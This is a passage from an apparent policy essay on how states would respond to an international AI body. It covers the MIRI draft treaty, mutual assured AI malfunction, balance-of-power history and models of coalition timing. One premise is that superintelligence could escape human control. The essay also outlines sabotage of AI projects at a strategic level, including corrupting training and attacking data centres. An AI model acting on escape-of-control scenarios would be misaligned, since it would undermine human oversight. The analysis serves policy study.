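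The threat the coalition poses to other states depends on its weapons. An off-switch built into AI chips can shut down a data centre but can't be used to seize territory. A bomber that can destroy an illegal data centre can also destroy a barracks or a parliament, so other states would find it much harder to judge its owner's intentions. Even the off-switch would become a more general weapon if hospitals and banks came to depend on the same chips.

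Governments act on what they believe about attack and defence, and they can be wrong. Before 1914, many European generals thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly. Trenches and machine guns then favoured the defenders for most of the war. A government could similarly panic about an AI system it could defend against fairly easily, or trust defences that no longer worked.

### Cyberweapons as a by-product

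A joint developer could build an AI system able to carry out cyberattacks even if it had no interest in weapons. An AI system that writes good software needs to be able to find mistakes in it, and some of those mistakes would let an intruder in. Trying to exploit a flaw is a common way to confirm that it is serious. The same skills can be used to repair software or break into it, so other states could learn little about the developer's intentions from what its AI could do.

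Recent evidence suggests that this capability already exists. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests frontier AI, reported in May 2026 that models were improving at its cyber tasks faster than earlier trends had suggested. In November 2024, Google announced that its AI system Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release, but an attacker who found it first could have kept it secret until the release. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks cybersecurity as a serious danger and sets two levels for it, "High" and "Critical".

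A joint developer with the world's best AI would almost certainly be able to break into some important computers, though defeating a major government's defences is much harder than finding a flaw in one program. Like an AI company, it could keep its strongest cyber tools for a small group of trusted users and train its public models to refuse dangerous requests. Non-members would still have to trust whoever held the unrestricted version.

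It is less clear that attackers would keep the advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water plants. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed. Operators often can't shut these systems down to install an update, and some of the software came from companies that no longer exist. Programs that are updated often, such as the Chrome browser, are harder to attack.

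The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how much slow updates matter. Microsoft had released a fix for the security flaw in March, but the attack spread through computers whose owners hadn't installed it, including many in British hospitals. WannaCry exploited the flaw with a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of.

AI could eventually help defenders more than attackers, because a software company can use it to search its own code for flaws before selling it. Rich countries with new equipment would probably benefit first. A country whose water plants ran on 20-year-old computers might have good reason to fear a joint developer long after its neighbours had stopped worrying.

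### A treaty that would authorise attacks

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think superintelligence built with current methods would probably escape human control and could kill everyone. Their draft treaty would therefore give an enforcing coalition very strong powers. They acknowledged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign it.

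The two governments would run the coalition through its Executive Council. As long as they were the council's only members, both would have to agree to every new decision it made. Either could also veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, which would employ the experts and coordinate inspections. The council could amend the treaty by itself, and it could ignore changes that other coalition members recommended.

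The draft restricts three things:

- Training may not use more than 10²⁴ operations, or individual calculations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times that number. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both at the site.
- Chips must be in declared and monitored buildings if a group of them is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025. Members would have 120 days to find and move them.
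- Research may not make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The draft also restricts work on better AI chips.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to break. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a laboratory with undeclared chips could run small experiments but would struggle to complete a forbidden run. Better methods could defeat these limits, which is why the draft restricts research. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, in a little over four years developers could achieve with 10²² operations what now takes 10²⁴.

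Inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor the declared data centres. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If there was credible evidence of a secret site, the council could demand access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. Both council members, the United States and China, would have to approve each demand, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, but a country such as Brazil could not. The technical body would also have to give everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments.

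A member could take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that a state was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The target would not have to be a member. Except in an emergency, the attacker would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was over, and it could not use the attack to annex territory or replace a government.

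The Executive Council would review each attack but would not have to approve it beforehand. Because the council can act only by consensus, it could not formally condemn an American attack unless the United States agreed. The limits would therefore be weakest for the two countries with the greatest power to attack.

### How a non-member would read the treaty

A government outside the coalition would probably notice first that it could become a target by doing very little. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations. A non-member could therefore risk an attack by training a model that would have been unremarkable in 2025, even if it only wanted to improve a translation service.

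The trade rules would affect a non-member sooner than an attack would. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need the technical body's authorisation to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. The authorisation rule is meant to keep chips out of illegal AI projects, but it would also let two foreign governments limit a country's supply of computers.

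A hesitant government also could not try membership for a few years and then leave freely. It could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The other members could still attack it afterwards if they thought it was building superintelligence.

For a state with no frontier AI, the draft would add little to the force that others could use against it. The United States and China can already do great damage to most countries. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and they needed no treaty to bomb Iran in 2025.

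The body's power to attack would make a bigger difference to whether anyone objected to an attack. Members would agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or punish the attacker for it. Russia and China condemned the 2025 strikes on Iran. If they had belonged to a coalition like this one and the target had been an illegal data centre, they might have promised in advance to accept the strikes. A weak state that has relied on one great power to restrain another would lose some of that protection.

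Because any member could attack, some non-members might worry most about their neighbours. If India joined and Pakistan did not, Pakistani generals could fear that India would use a data centre with an unclear purpose as an excuse for air strikes. The ban on taking territory might reassure them a little, but the two countries could be at war before the council had reviewed the evidence.

The MIRI researchers argue that being explicit about attacks makes deterrence more effective and allows the treaty to restrain those attacks. This is a fair point, because states already attack one another under fewer rules than the treaty would set. But the rules would reassure a non-member only if it expected somebody to enforce them against the attacker.

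### Would rivals sabotage the body?

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states would attack dangerous AI projects even without a treaty. They call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear stand-off of mutual assured destruction. If a rival nears superintelligence and loses control of it, every country is in danger, and if the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that other great powers would sabotage the project in either case, and that expecting sabotage would discourage anyone from trying to get far ahead.

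An attacker could begin by spying on the developer, then secretly corrupt the training so that the AI turned out worse than expected. It could then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centre. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. A buried data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

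Hendrycks and colleagues mention an international project only briefly, as a less popular version of a single project with a monopoly on advanced AI. Part of their argument would clearly apply to it, since being international would not protect anyone if the project lost control of its AI. But the fear of domination would mostly be limited to states with no say in the project.

Members would also find it easier than outsiders to sabotage the project, because they could place engineers inside it. This would give each important member an informal veto, which might reassure it about joining but would also let one suspicious government wreck the project.

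In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates how likely MAIM is to work against an American project. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack and delay the American project by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work.

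These are one researcher's judgements, but the same steps can help assess an international project. Suppose the United States and China ran it together and Russia stayed out. Russia might be just as afraid of losing its power, so the 70% could stay the same. But it would have to attack a project that mattered to two nuclear powers, which would probably be harder to intimidate together. If the other two chances fell to 30% and 40%, the overall chance would be about 8%. This could be too low. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

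Small states would have even less chance of stopping the project this way. They could not credibly threaten to bomb a data centre in Nevada, and its owners might easily withstand their cyberattacks. MAIM would therefore do little to protect most countries from a body led by both the United States and China.

Some critics object that AI development has no clear event, like a missile launch, after which a state would know to attack. A developer can add a few thousand chips at a time, and no single addition seems worth a war. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country ever would. A threatened state could also start with minor sabotage to show that it was serious.

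Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubts that the threat would be believable, because he thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he adds that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Each would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and might attack by mistake. He also thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, but MAIM requires both to be ready to strike first.

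Mazarr's objection about the number of targets is weaker for a joint developer such as MAGIC, because an attacker would have to stop only one facility. The body could make itself safer by spreading its data centres across several continents, but outsiders might see this as preparation for conflict.

He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and earlier in some fields than in others. A body whose AI excelled at mathematics might still need years to test drugs or build factories. If he is right, non-members would have less reason to fear sudden domination. But Hendrycks and colleagues think automated research might produce ten years of progress in one. A cautious government would have to consider both possibilities, and the second would make it much more suspicious of a body that kept its research secret.

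An attack might also fail to end the danger. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret weapons programme. Frontier AI would be harder to hide than some kinds of nuclear research because it needs enormous amounts of electricity. But if an AI body bombed one country's data centre, other non-members might start building theirs underground.

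### Ways to look less dangerous

*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) explains that when a state changes its military posture to show peaceful motives, it often becomes more vulnerable to attack. An AI body would face a similar tradeoff, because most ways to make it less frightening would also make it worse at stopping violators.

The body could use its AI to find flaws in common software and give the fixes to everyone, including non-members. If this worked well enough, defence would gain the advantage over attack, and states would have less to fear from the body even if they didn't trust it. But the fixes would also protect secret AI laboratories, making it harder for the body to spy on or disable them.

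Outsiders would not know whether the body had disclosed every software flaw it found. If it found 1,000 and disclosed 990, the other ten might be enough to attack with. The National Security Agency reportedly used the flaw behind WannaCry for years before telling Microsoft about it. The body could invite foreign technicians to watch its search for flaws, but they might steal what they found and use it before anyone had installed the fixes.

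The body could instead only report violations and leave enforcement to its member states. It would then have no forces for anyone to fear, but punishment could be slow. The IAEA's board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions 15 months later, in December 2006. A company can train a frontier model in a few months. Governments might also protect their allies from punishment, as they often do in the Security Council.

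If the body left enforcement to its members, those members could still threaten other states. The technical body MIRI proposes would have no army, but a non-member would still have to worry about American and Chinese missiles. A stricter treaty could require approval from several governments in different regions before anyone attacked. This would make it harder for India to use the treaty as an excuse to bomb Pakistan, but it would also delay attacks and give a violator's allies time to warn it.

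States would know how to avoid an attack if the body published its threshold for launching one. Suppose it promised to act only against training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A cautious government could stay well below that number and feel fairly safe, while an ambitious one could stop at 9 × 10²³. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of that size a year later would match a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations today, which is well over the limit, but it would still be permitted.

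The body would therefore have to lower the threshold from time to time, and a project that was safe in January could become a target in July. Under the MIRI draft, in an emergency the Director-General of the technical body could change the threshold immediately, for up to 30 days, without the council's approval. This would help the coalition respond to a sudden discovery, but a published threshold reassures people less if one official can change it overnight. A vague threshold would be harder to exploit, but even honest governments would have to guess what was safe.

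A promise not to attack first would probably reassure non-members most. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China make such a promise about each other's AI programmes, while protecting their own networks and data centres against attack. An AI body that made the same promise to non-members would have to rely on sanctions and restrictions on chip sales. These measures could work against many countries, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI. They would work less well against China, which makes some AI chips itself, and they would not satisfy the MIRI researchers, who think that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

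Remote off-switches might be a reasonable compromise. The MIRI researchers suggest that American and Chinese officials could each have a switch that permanently shut down the other country's large groups of chips. A body could offer non-members chips with a similar switch but require several governments to agree before anyone used it. Non-members would have less reason to fear an air strike, and the body could still stop a dangerous project that used chips it had supplied. But it could not switch off chips that a country had made itself, and a hacker who gained control of the switches could shut down data centres around the world.

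## Would states resist before the body was dominant, afterwards or not at all?

A government that accepted chips that could be switched off from abroad would find it harder to resist the body later, so it would have to consider when to resist, as well as whether to. Resisting early might wreck a body that would never have harmed it, but by the time the government had proof of bad intentions, the body might be too strong to resist.

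Waltz expected states to oppose growing power. In a passage that Schweller quotes, he wrote that excessive power provokes opposition whether one state or a coalition of states holds it. An enforcing coalition would have such power from the start, and a joint developer might gain it later. European history supports Waltz fairly well, but history elsewhere often doesn't.

### Land powers and sea powers

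Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* covers five centuries of great-power alliances. In Europe, other states usually feared the power with the strongest army. On the oceans, the leader was the state with the strongest navy, which was first Portugal, then the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. The study compares how concentrated power was with how often other great powers allied against the leader and how many joined.

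Such alliances were frequent in Europe, where Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all eventually faced several great powers at once. They were much rarer against the leading naval power. When naval power was more concentrated, these alliances were fewer and smaller, and great powers allied with the leading naval power more often than against it.

Levy and Thompson think this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. Britain's navy could blockade France but couldn't govern it. Britain also paid Austria, Prussia and Russia to fight Napoleon, so some states that sided with the leading sea power were balancing against a more dangerous land power.

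A joint developer would resemble a sea power in that it could reach distant countries without occupying them and would have to trade for chips. But a navy can't read a foreign government's messages or interfere with the computers that control its missiles. If the developer's AI could do that, other states might fear the developer as Europeans feared Napoleon.

An enforcing coalition would also limit what other states could build, which leading sea powers rarely tried to do. One exception was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which Japan accepted a battleship limit three-fifths as high as Britain's or America's. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended in 1936. Only four states have led at sea since 1500, so much of the general pattern may also reflect how those particular states behaved.

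### Where balancing failed

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain European history, so that history can't show that balancing is universal. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, therefore collected eight studies of other places and periods, including the ancient Middle East, India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They concluded that this evidence contradicts much of what scholars believed about the balance of power.

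A strong state can break up a coalition against it, as Qin did in ancient China. By the third century BCE, Qin was the strongest of seven major states. The other six sometimes allied against it, but Qin bribed their ministers and made separate deals with their rulers. It conquered the last of them in 221 BCE. An AI body could break up a coalition without fighting, by offering each hesitant state a better deal than its neighbours had.

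Assyria's neighbours did better for a while. In 853 BCE about a dozen rulers put aside their quarrels and fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar, in modern Syria. They seem to have slowed its advance, but their alliance later broke up, and by about 700 BCE Assyria dominated most of the region.

Rome's rise is a warning to states that join a body for protection. Around 200 BCE, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against the king of Macedonia, who was closer and more threatening. Rome defeated him, and by 146 BCE it controlled Macedonia and Greece. Balancing against him was sensible, but it also helped bring a much stronger power into the region.

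In East Asia, states often accepted a dominant power without much resistance. Korea and Vietnam usually acknowledged China's higher rank, sent it tribute and traded with it. But they did not accept everything China did. Vietnam drove out a Chinese occupation in the 1420s and then went back to paying tribute. States might likewise accept an AI body's leadership much more readily than inspectors with the power to close their laboratories.

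Some states also fell after becoming dominant. The Qin empire collapsed about 15 years after its final conquest, mostly because of internal rebellions. The Assyrian capital, Nineveh, fell in 612 BCE to an alliance of the Medes and the Babylonians, whom Assyria had long ruled. Both empires relied on soldiers and officials who could change sides. A joint developer that used AI in place of soldiers and officials might be much harder to overthrow, so states that failed to stop it early could not count on being able to stop it later.

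These cases are not a random sample, so we can't tell from them how often balancing fails. Ancient rulers also had to send messengers on horseback, while governments today can discuss a threat within the hour. But faster communication would not have stopped ministers from taking Qin's bribes.

Daniel Nexon, a political scientist who reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory, wrote in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) that the evidence contradicts the theory's stronger versions. He thought a weaker version might hold if it separated what states try to do from how the system turns out. The alliance at Qarqar fits this version because its members balanced against Assyria and their successors still came under Assyrian rule.

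### The security curve

In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), the political scientist Davide Fiammenghi tried to explain why states sometimes resist a growing power and sometimes side with it. He plotted a state's security, meaning its chance of survival, against its power relative to other states. On his curve, security rises, then falls, then rises again as power grows.

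While a state is weak, extra power makes it safer. Its allies welcome a stronger partner, and although its adversaries may dislike its growth, the threat is still too small to justify organising against it.

Once the state passes what Fiammenghi calls the security threshold, extra power makes it less safe. Its allies are already well protected, and they begin to fear its control over them more than they fear their enemies. Some leave, which encourages its rivals. Neutral states realise they may have to submit if one side wins outright, so some join the opposition. Germany, for example, was much stronger in 1908 than in 1887 but less secure, because Bismarck's network of agreements had gone and France, Russia and Britain had drawn together.

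If the state keeps growing, it may reach the absolute security threshold, beyond which no coalition could defeat it. Other states then have little choice but to side with it, and extra power makes it safer again. Fiammenghi gives Macedonia and Rome as examples of powers too large for their rivals to defeat.

A state can also stop short of dominance. Fiammenghi thinks Britain and Russia showed restraint after 1815 because each was close to the security threshold and had just seen Napoleon defeated. He also considers whether a dominant state could avoid opposition by giving its opponents benefits, as many proposals for an AI body would do.

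He argues against judging the result by counting the states on each side. Napoleon had many small allies, such as Denmark and Saxony, but they mattered far less to France's survival than Austria, Britain and Russia did. An AI body could similarly have 150 members and still be insecure if one powerful outsider could build a rival system.

The theory is hard to test because states might tolerate a body that is too weak to worry about or one that is too strong to stop. An observer who saw no resistance would need a separate measure of the body's power to tell which it was.

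The curve suggests different histories for the three designs:

- An inspectorate would probably stay on the first rising part. Its strength would consist mainly of being good at finding violations, which would make most members safer. It could cross the security threshold if it gained the power to close data centres by itself, or if its findings regularly went to one great power.
- A joint developer could travel the whole curve. Its members would welcome its early successes. They might start to resist when its AI became powerful enough to frighten them, but they would have to succeed before it could manage without their chips and engineers.
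- An enforcing coalition would start at a point that depended on its members. If the United States led it without China, it would probably begin on the falling part, because China would have both the motive and the means to organise opposition. If the two led it together, most other states would have no hope of defeating it even on the first day.

The members of a joint developer could try to copy Britain's restraint by limiting how capable its AI became. But they would have to convince outsiders that the limit was real, and they might abandon it if they suspected someone else was secretly catching up.

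### Why did no coalition form against the United States?

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States was much stronger than any other country. Waltz called this unnatural and expected other states to restore a balance. According to Kaufman and colleagues, the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said in 1999 that all of French foreign policy aimed at a world with several centres of power. Yet France remained an American ally, and in 2009 it returned to NATO's integrated military command, which it had left in 1966.

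William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the United States was so far ahead in economic, military and technological power at once that no likely coalition could match it. It was also an ocean away from the other major powers, which were close to one another. If China or Russia tried to catch up, its neighbours would probably become alarmed before Washington did. In Fiammenghi's terms, the United States had passed the absolute security threshold.

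Walt's theory implies instead that states did not resist the United States because they did not feel very threatened by it. Ikenberry would point to the institutions through which America's allies could influence it. Levy and Thompson see the United States as another leading sea power, and such powers rarely provoke large coalitions against them.

If Wohlforth is right, an AI body that became strong enough would be fairly safe from resistance even if it behaved badly, but if Walt or Ikenberry is right, it would have to keep behaving well. The American case can't settle which explanation is right, because the United States was extremely strong, distant, and on good terms with most rich countries at the same time.

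In separate articles in 2005, Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued that states had begun to resist the United States in quieter ways, known as soft balancing. Their main example was opposition to the 2003 Iraq war. France, Germany and Russia worked to deny the United States UN authorisation, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from its territory. Pape warned that such cooperation could eventually lead to military balancing if the United States kept acting alone.

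Paul thought soft balancing was likely when states worried about the leading power but did not fear for their existence and still wanted what it provided. Many members of a joint developer could be in this position. They might resent its control over AI research but rely on it for new medicines, so they would obstruct it in committees while still paying their dues.

Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth replied in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005) that the evidence had simpler explanations. States oppose American policies because they disagree with them, want to make money, have security problems in their own region, or need to win elections. Russia sold weapons to China partly to keep its arms factories open. German Chancellor Gerhard Schröder opposed the Iraq war during a close election campaign, when most voters opposed it too. Kaufman and colleagues recount that Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander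 similarly thought soft balancing was just a new name for ordinary diplomatic friction.

This is a good objection to treating every refusal as a response to American power, and it would also apply to an AI body. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines to a joint developer, it might be afraid of the developer or protecting a Dutch company's sales to someone else. Either way, the developer would not get the machines. Soft balancing did not stop the invasion of Iraq because the United States already had the troops it needed, but it could stop a new joint developer that had not yet acquired its chips.

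Stronger resistance to the United States came later, mostly from China. China's economy grew from about an eighth the size of the American economy in 2000 to about 70% in 2020, by which time China had also built the world's largest navy by number of ships. Stuenkel (2015) thought China's island-building in the South China Sea could probably count as balancing against the United States, and that its support for Russia was partly a hedge in case the United States tried to isolate China. He did not count the many new institutions China had founded as balancing, because they also let China choose the rules that suited it on each issue.

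China could wait because nobody stopped it from growing. An AI body might not let outsiders catch up in this way. A government that understood this would have a stronger reason to object at the start than China had in 1991.

### How long would opponents have?

A simple model shows how quickly states could lose the chance to resist. Suppose a group of opponents has a fixed strength of 60, while the body starts at 20 and doubles its strength every year. The body's strength after t years is 20 × 2ᵗ, so it matches its opponents after about 1.6 years, or 19 months. After two years its strength is 80, a third more than its opponents'.

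The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the model | When the body overtakes its opponents |
|---|---|
| None | 19 months |
| The body doubles every six months | 10 months |
| The body doubles every two years | 38 months |
| The opponents double their own strength every two years | 38 months |
| The opponents can agree to use only 40 of their 60 | 12 months |
| One opponent with a strength of 15 joins the body | 7 months |

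In the last row, the new member brings its existing strength but does not speed up the body's growth. Its joining still greatly weakens the opposition, because its strength of 15 moves from the opposition to the body.

The opponents would also lose time before they acted. If they noticed the danger only when the body had reached 40, a year would already have passed and they would have seven months left. Governments can form a military coalition that quickly in an emergency. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States had more than 30 partners ready for war by the following January. But that coalition responded to an invasion everyone could see. Governments took about three years to negotiate the NPT and almost two more to bring it into force.

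The body could overtake its opponents without becoming dominant. A country with nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger enemy as long as some of its missiles would survive an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a dispute about whether AI could change this. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and missile launchers or make missile defence almost perfect. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods designed by a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, Russia could keep refusing the body's demands for many years after the body overtook it, while a country without nuclear weapons would find that much harder.

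### How one state can stop a coalition

In the timing model the opponents act as a group, but each real government would want to know what the others intended to do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that the result can depend on very small differences between participants. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning works for states.

Suppose ten states might resist the body. The first will resist even if no other state does. The second will resist once one other state has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. When the first state resists, the second follows, then the third, until all ten are resisting.

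Now suppose the second state becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two others to resist first. The first state then resists alone, because no other state is willing to follow it. Only the second state's views have changed, so an interviewer who spoke to all ten governments beforehand would have found hardly any difference between the case that ends in united opposition and the case that ends with one state resisting.

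The body could therefore prevent a large coalition by making a generous offer to one state, as Qin did with its rivals. But it would have to know which state to choose, and governments have good reason to hide how easily they would give up.

The opponents could also get resistance spreading again by coordinating. In the changed example, the second and third states are each waiting for two others to resist. If they promise to act together, each can count on the other and on the first state, and resistance spreads to all ten. A treaty that takes effect only after several governments have signed it works in much the same way, because no signatory has to act alone.

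Joining can spread as resistance does. If one of ten states would join the body without waiting for others, a second would join once one other had, a third once two had, and so on, all ten would end up as members. If the second state instead waited for two others, only the first would join. The last state to join might have little enthusiasm and sign mainly because all its trading partners have. Several such members might leave together if an important member withdrew.

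Something like this happened with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Britain announced on 12 March 2015 that it would apply to join, and France, Germany and Italy did the same within a week. They may have been following Britain, but they had also been considering the bank for months for similar commercial reasons, so the timing alone can't show how much each country's decision depended on the others.

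Granovetter's model gives every participant equal influence, which is a serious limitation here. If China joined the body, dozens of governments might change their minds at once, while Fiji's decision might affect nobody. The model also assumes that each state can see what the others have done. A government that secretly trained a forbidden AI system would be resisting, but it would not encourage others to resist.

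### Flocking to the winner or uniting against it

Some people who expect very rapid AI progress think governments will rush to ally with whichever country seems likely to build superintelligence first. If the winner will have power over everyone, a weaker state may want to join while its support is still worth something, hoping to influence what the AI does. If enough states did this, the result could be a single global project with most countries as members.

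Others expect rivals to unite against a bid for AI dominance, as European states eventually did against Napoleon. Similar reasoning leads some to expect great powers to sabotage one another's AI projects, although sabotage doesn't require an alliance.

One of the main differences between these forecasts is how quickly the leader could turn better AI into military dominance. If it took ten years, rivals could build alliances, steal the leader's methods and expand their own programmes. If it took only six months, most states would have to choose between joining and doing nothing. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of AI researchers thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance more than ten times faster in the five years after AI outperforms people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production,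 which would give opponents more time.

Governments would also need to identify the likely winner before the contest is over in order to flock to it, or recognise the danger while a coalition could still stop it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that present tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same project and reach opposite conclusions about who was ahead. Rendall and colleagues also think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it.

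These two assumptions can combine in several ways:

- If progress is slow and visible, a counter-coalition is most likely, because states can see the danger and have time to organise.
- If progress is fast and visible, weak states will probably rush to join. A few strong ones may attack instead, and Rendall and colleagues think great powers would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.
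- If progress is slow but hidden, governments will probably hedge.
- If progress is fast and hidden, most states won't resist in time, because they won't know there is anything to resist. They may join afterwards simply because they have no alternative.

An international body would be easier to notice than a secret national project, because governments would have to negotiate its treaty and argue about its budget. But they might know very little about what its AI could do. Its council could meet in public for years while only a few engineers could enter the building where it did its most important research.

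Each forecast could also be right about different states. Most countries might join the likely winner while one or two great powers organised against it. Fiammenghi's warning about counting states would then matter, since the body could appear to have won over nearly the whole world and still face a serious challenge. A state that had backed the losing side might also sabotage the winner if it expected to gain very little from changing sides so late.

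The leader would also have to be willing to accept allies. A project that could already manage without foreign chips, money or troops would gain little from another member, and it might turn latecomers away or offer them almost nothing. This gives a weak state another reason to bargain early, even though doing so would increase its risk of choosing the wrong side.

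## Which states would stay out or break away first?

A state that bargains early must be able to refuse to join, and some states could manage without the body far better than others. The states most able to refuse at the start are probably not the ones that would leave ten years later.

### The three-factor test

A government's decision should depend mostly on how good its outside option is, how threatened it feels, and how much it gains from membership. The earlier joining calculation compared the gains with the outside option but left out the threat. To include it, let G be the value of membership minus the value of the autonomy the state gives up, T the extra danger that membership brings, and O the value of the outside option. The state joins if G − T is more than O. T is negative if the state would be safer inside, perhaps because a hostile neighbour is building frontier AI.

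Leaving also carries a penalty, C, which might include sanctions, a reputation for breaking promises or, under the MIRI draft treaty, the loss of the state's large groups of chips. A member leaves if G − T falls below O − C, so it may stay in a body it would no longer join.

The table uses invented numbers. At the founding, every state has a G of 4 and a T of 1, so membership is worth 3. Ten years later, the benefits have shrunk to a G of 2 and fear of the body has grown to a T of 2, so membership is worth nothing, and a state that leaves loses 1.

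| State | Outside option | At the founding | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6 | Stays out | Still outside |
| Middling | 2 | Joins | Leaves, because 2 − 1 is more than 0 |
| Weak | 0.5 | Joins | Stays, because 0.5 − 1 is less than 0 |

The strongest states would refuse to join. The states that break away later would be weaker ones that have a grievance and have kept enough AI capacity of their own to manage outside the body. The weakest states could not manage alone, so they could leave only if a great power offered to support them.

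An analyst has to measure these factors before the state decides, as with Schweller's types of state. The most useful cases are therefore those with some record of the ships, weapons or money a state had before its decision.

### Cities that revolted against Athens

The Delian League was an alliance of Greek cities formed in 478 BCE to keep fighting Persia after its invasion of Greece had failed. Athens commanded the fleet, and the other members supplied warships or paid tribute. The league came to resemble an enforcing coalition, because Athens had most of the military power and used it against members that tried to leave.

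Naxos left the Delian League in about 470 BCE, and Athens besieged the island and forced it back in. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, describes this as the first time the league broke its own terms by subjugating an ally. He doesn't record how many ships Naxos had or what it was afraid of, so we can learn almost nothing from this case about whether either led it to leave. He thought allies generally revolted mainly because they failed to deliver their tribute or ships, or refused to serve, and because the Athenians were strict about collecting what was due and used force on people who weren't used to it.

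Thasos is a better test. It revolted in 465 BCE after a quarrel with Athens over markets on the coast of Thrace and a mine Thasos owned. The city had its own fleet and was rich. According to Herodotus, its mines and mainland territory had brought in 200 to 300 talents a year before the Persian invasions. The league's first annual tribute from all its members was 460 talents. Thasos therefore had a good outside option, and Athens was threatening to take away part of the wealth that supported it.

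Cities had joined the league because they feared Persia, and that fear was also fading. Shortly before Thasos revolted, Athens and its allies destroyed or captured 200 Phoenician warships in Persian service at the river Eurymedon. With Persia weaker, members needed the league's protection less, and Athens looked like the greater danger. An AI body founded after a frightening accident could face the same problem once people stopped worrying about another accident.

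Thasos lost a battle at sea, and Athens besieged it. Sparta secretly promised to help by invading Athenian territory, but an earthquake and a revolt at home kept its army busy. In the third year Thasos surrendered its ships, its walls and the mine.

Mytilene, the main city on Lesbos, revolted against Athens in 428 BCE, when Lesbos and Chios were the only members of the Athenian alliance that still had their own fleets. According to Thucydides, its envoys told the Spartans that fear had held the alliance together more than friendship had. The Mytileneans had watched Athens subdue the weaker allies first and expected their turn to come once nobody was left to help them.

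The people of Lesbos had wanted to revolt even before Athens and Sparta went to war, but Sparta would not accept them, according to the text annotated in *The Revolt of Mytilene, 428-427 B.C.* (Trumbull, 2007). They later had to revolt earlier than planned because neighbours who disliked them had warned Athens. They were still building ships, walls and harbour defences, and waiting for archers and grain from the Black Sea. The Athenians, already suffering from plague and war, were alarmed at having to fight Lesbos, which had a fleet and untouched resources. But Mytilene surrendered in 427, before Sparta's relief fleet arrived.

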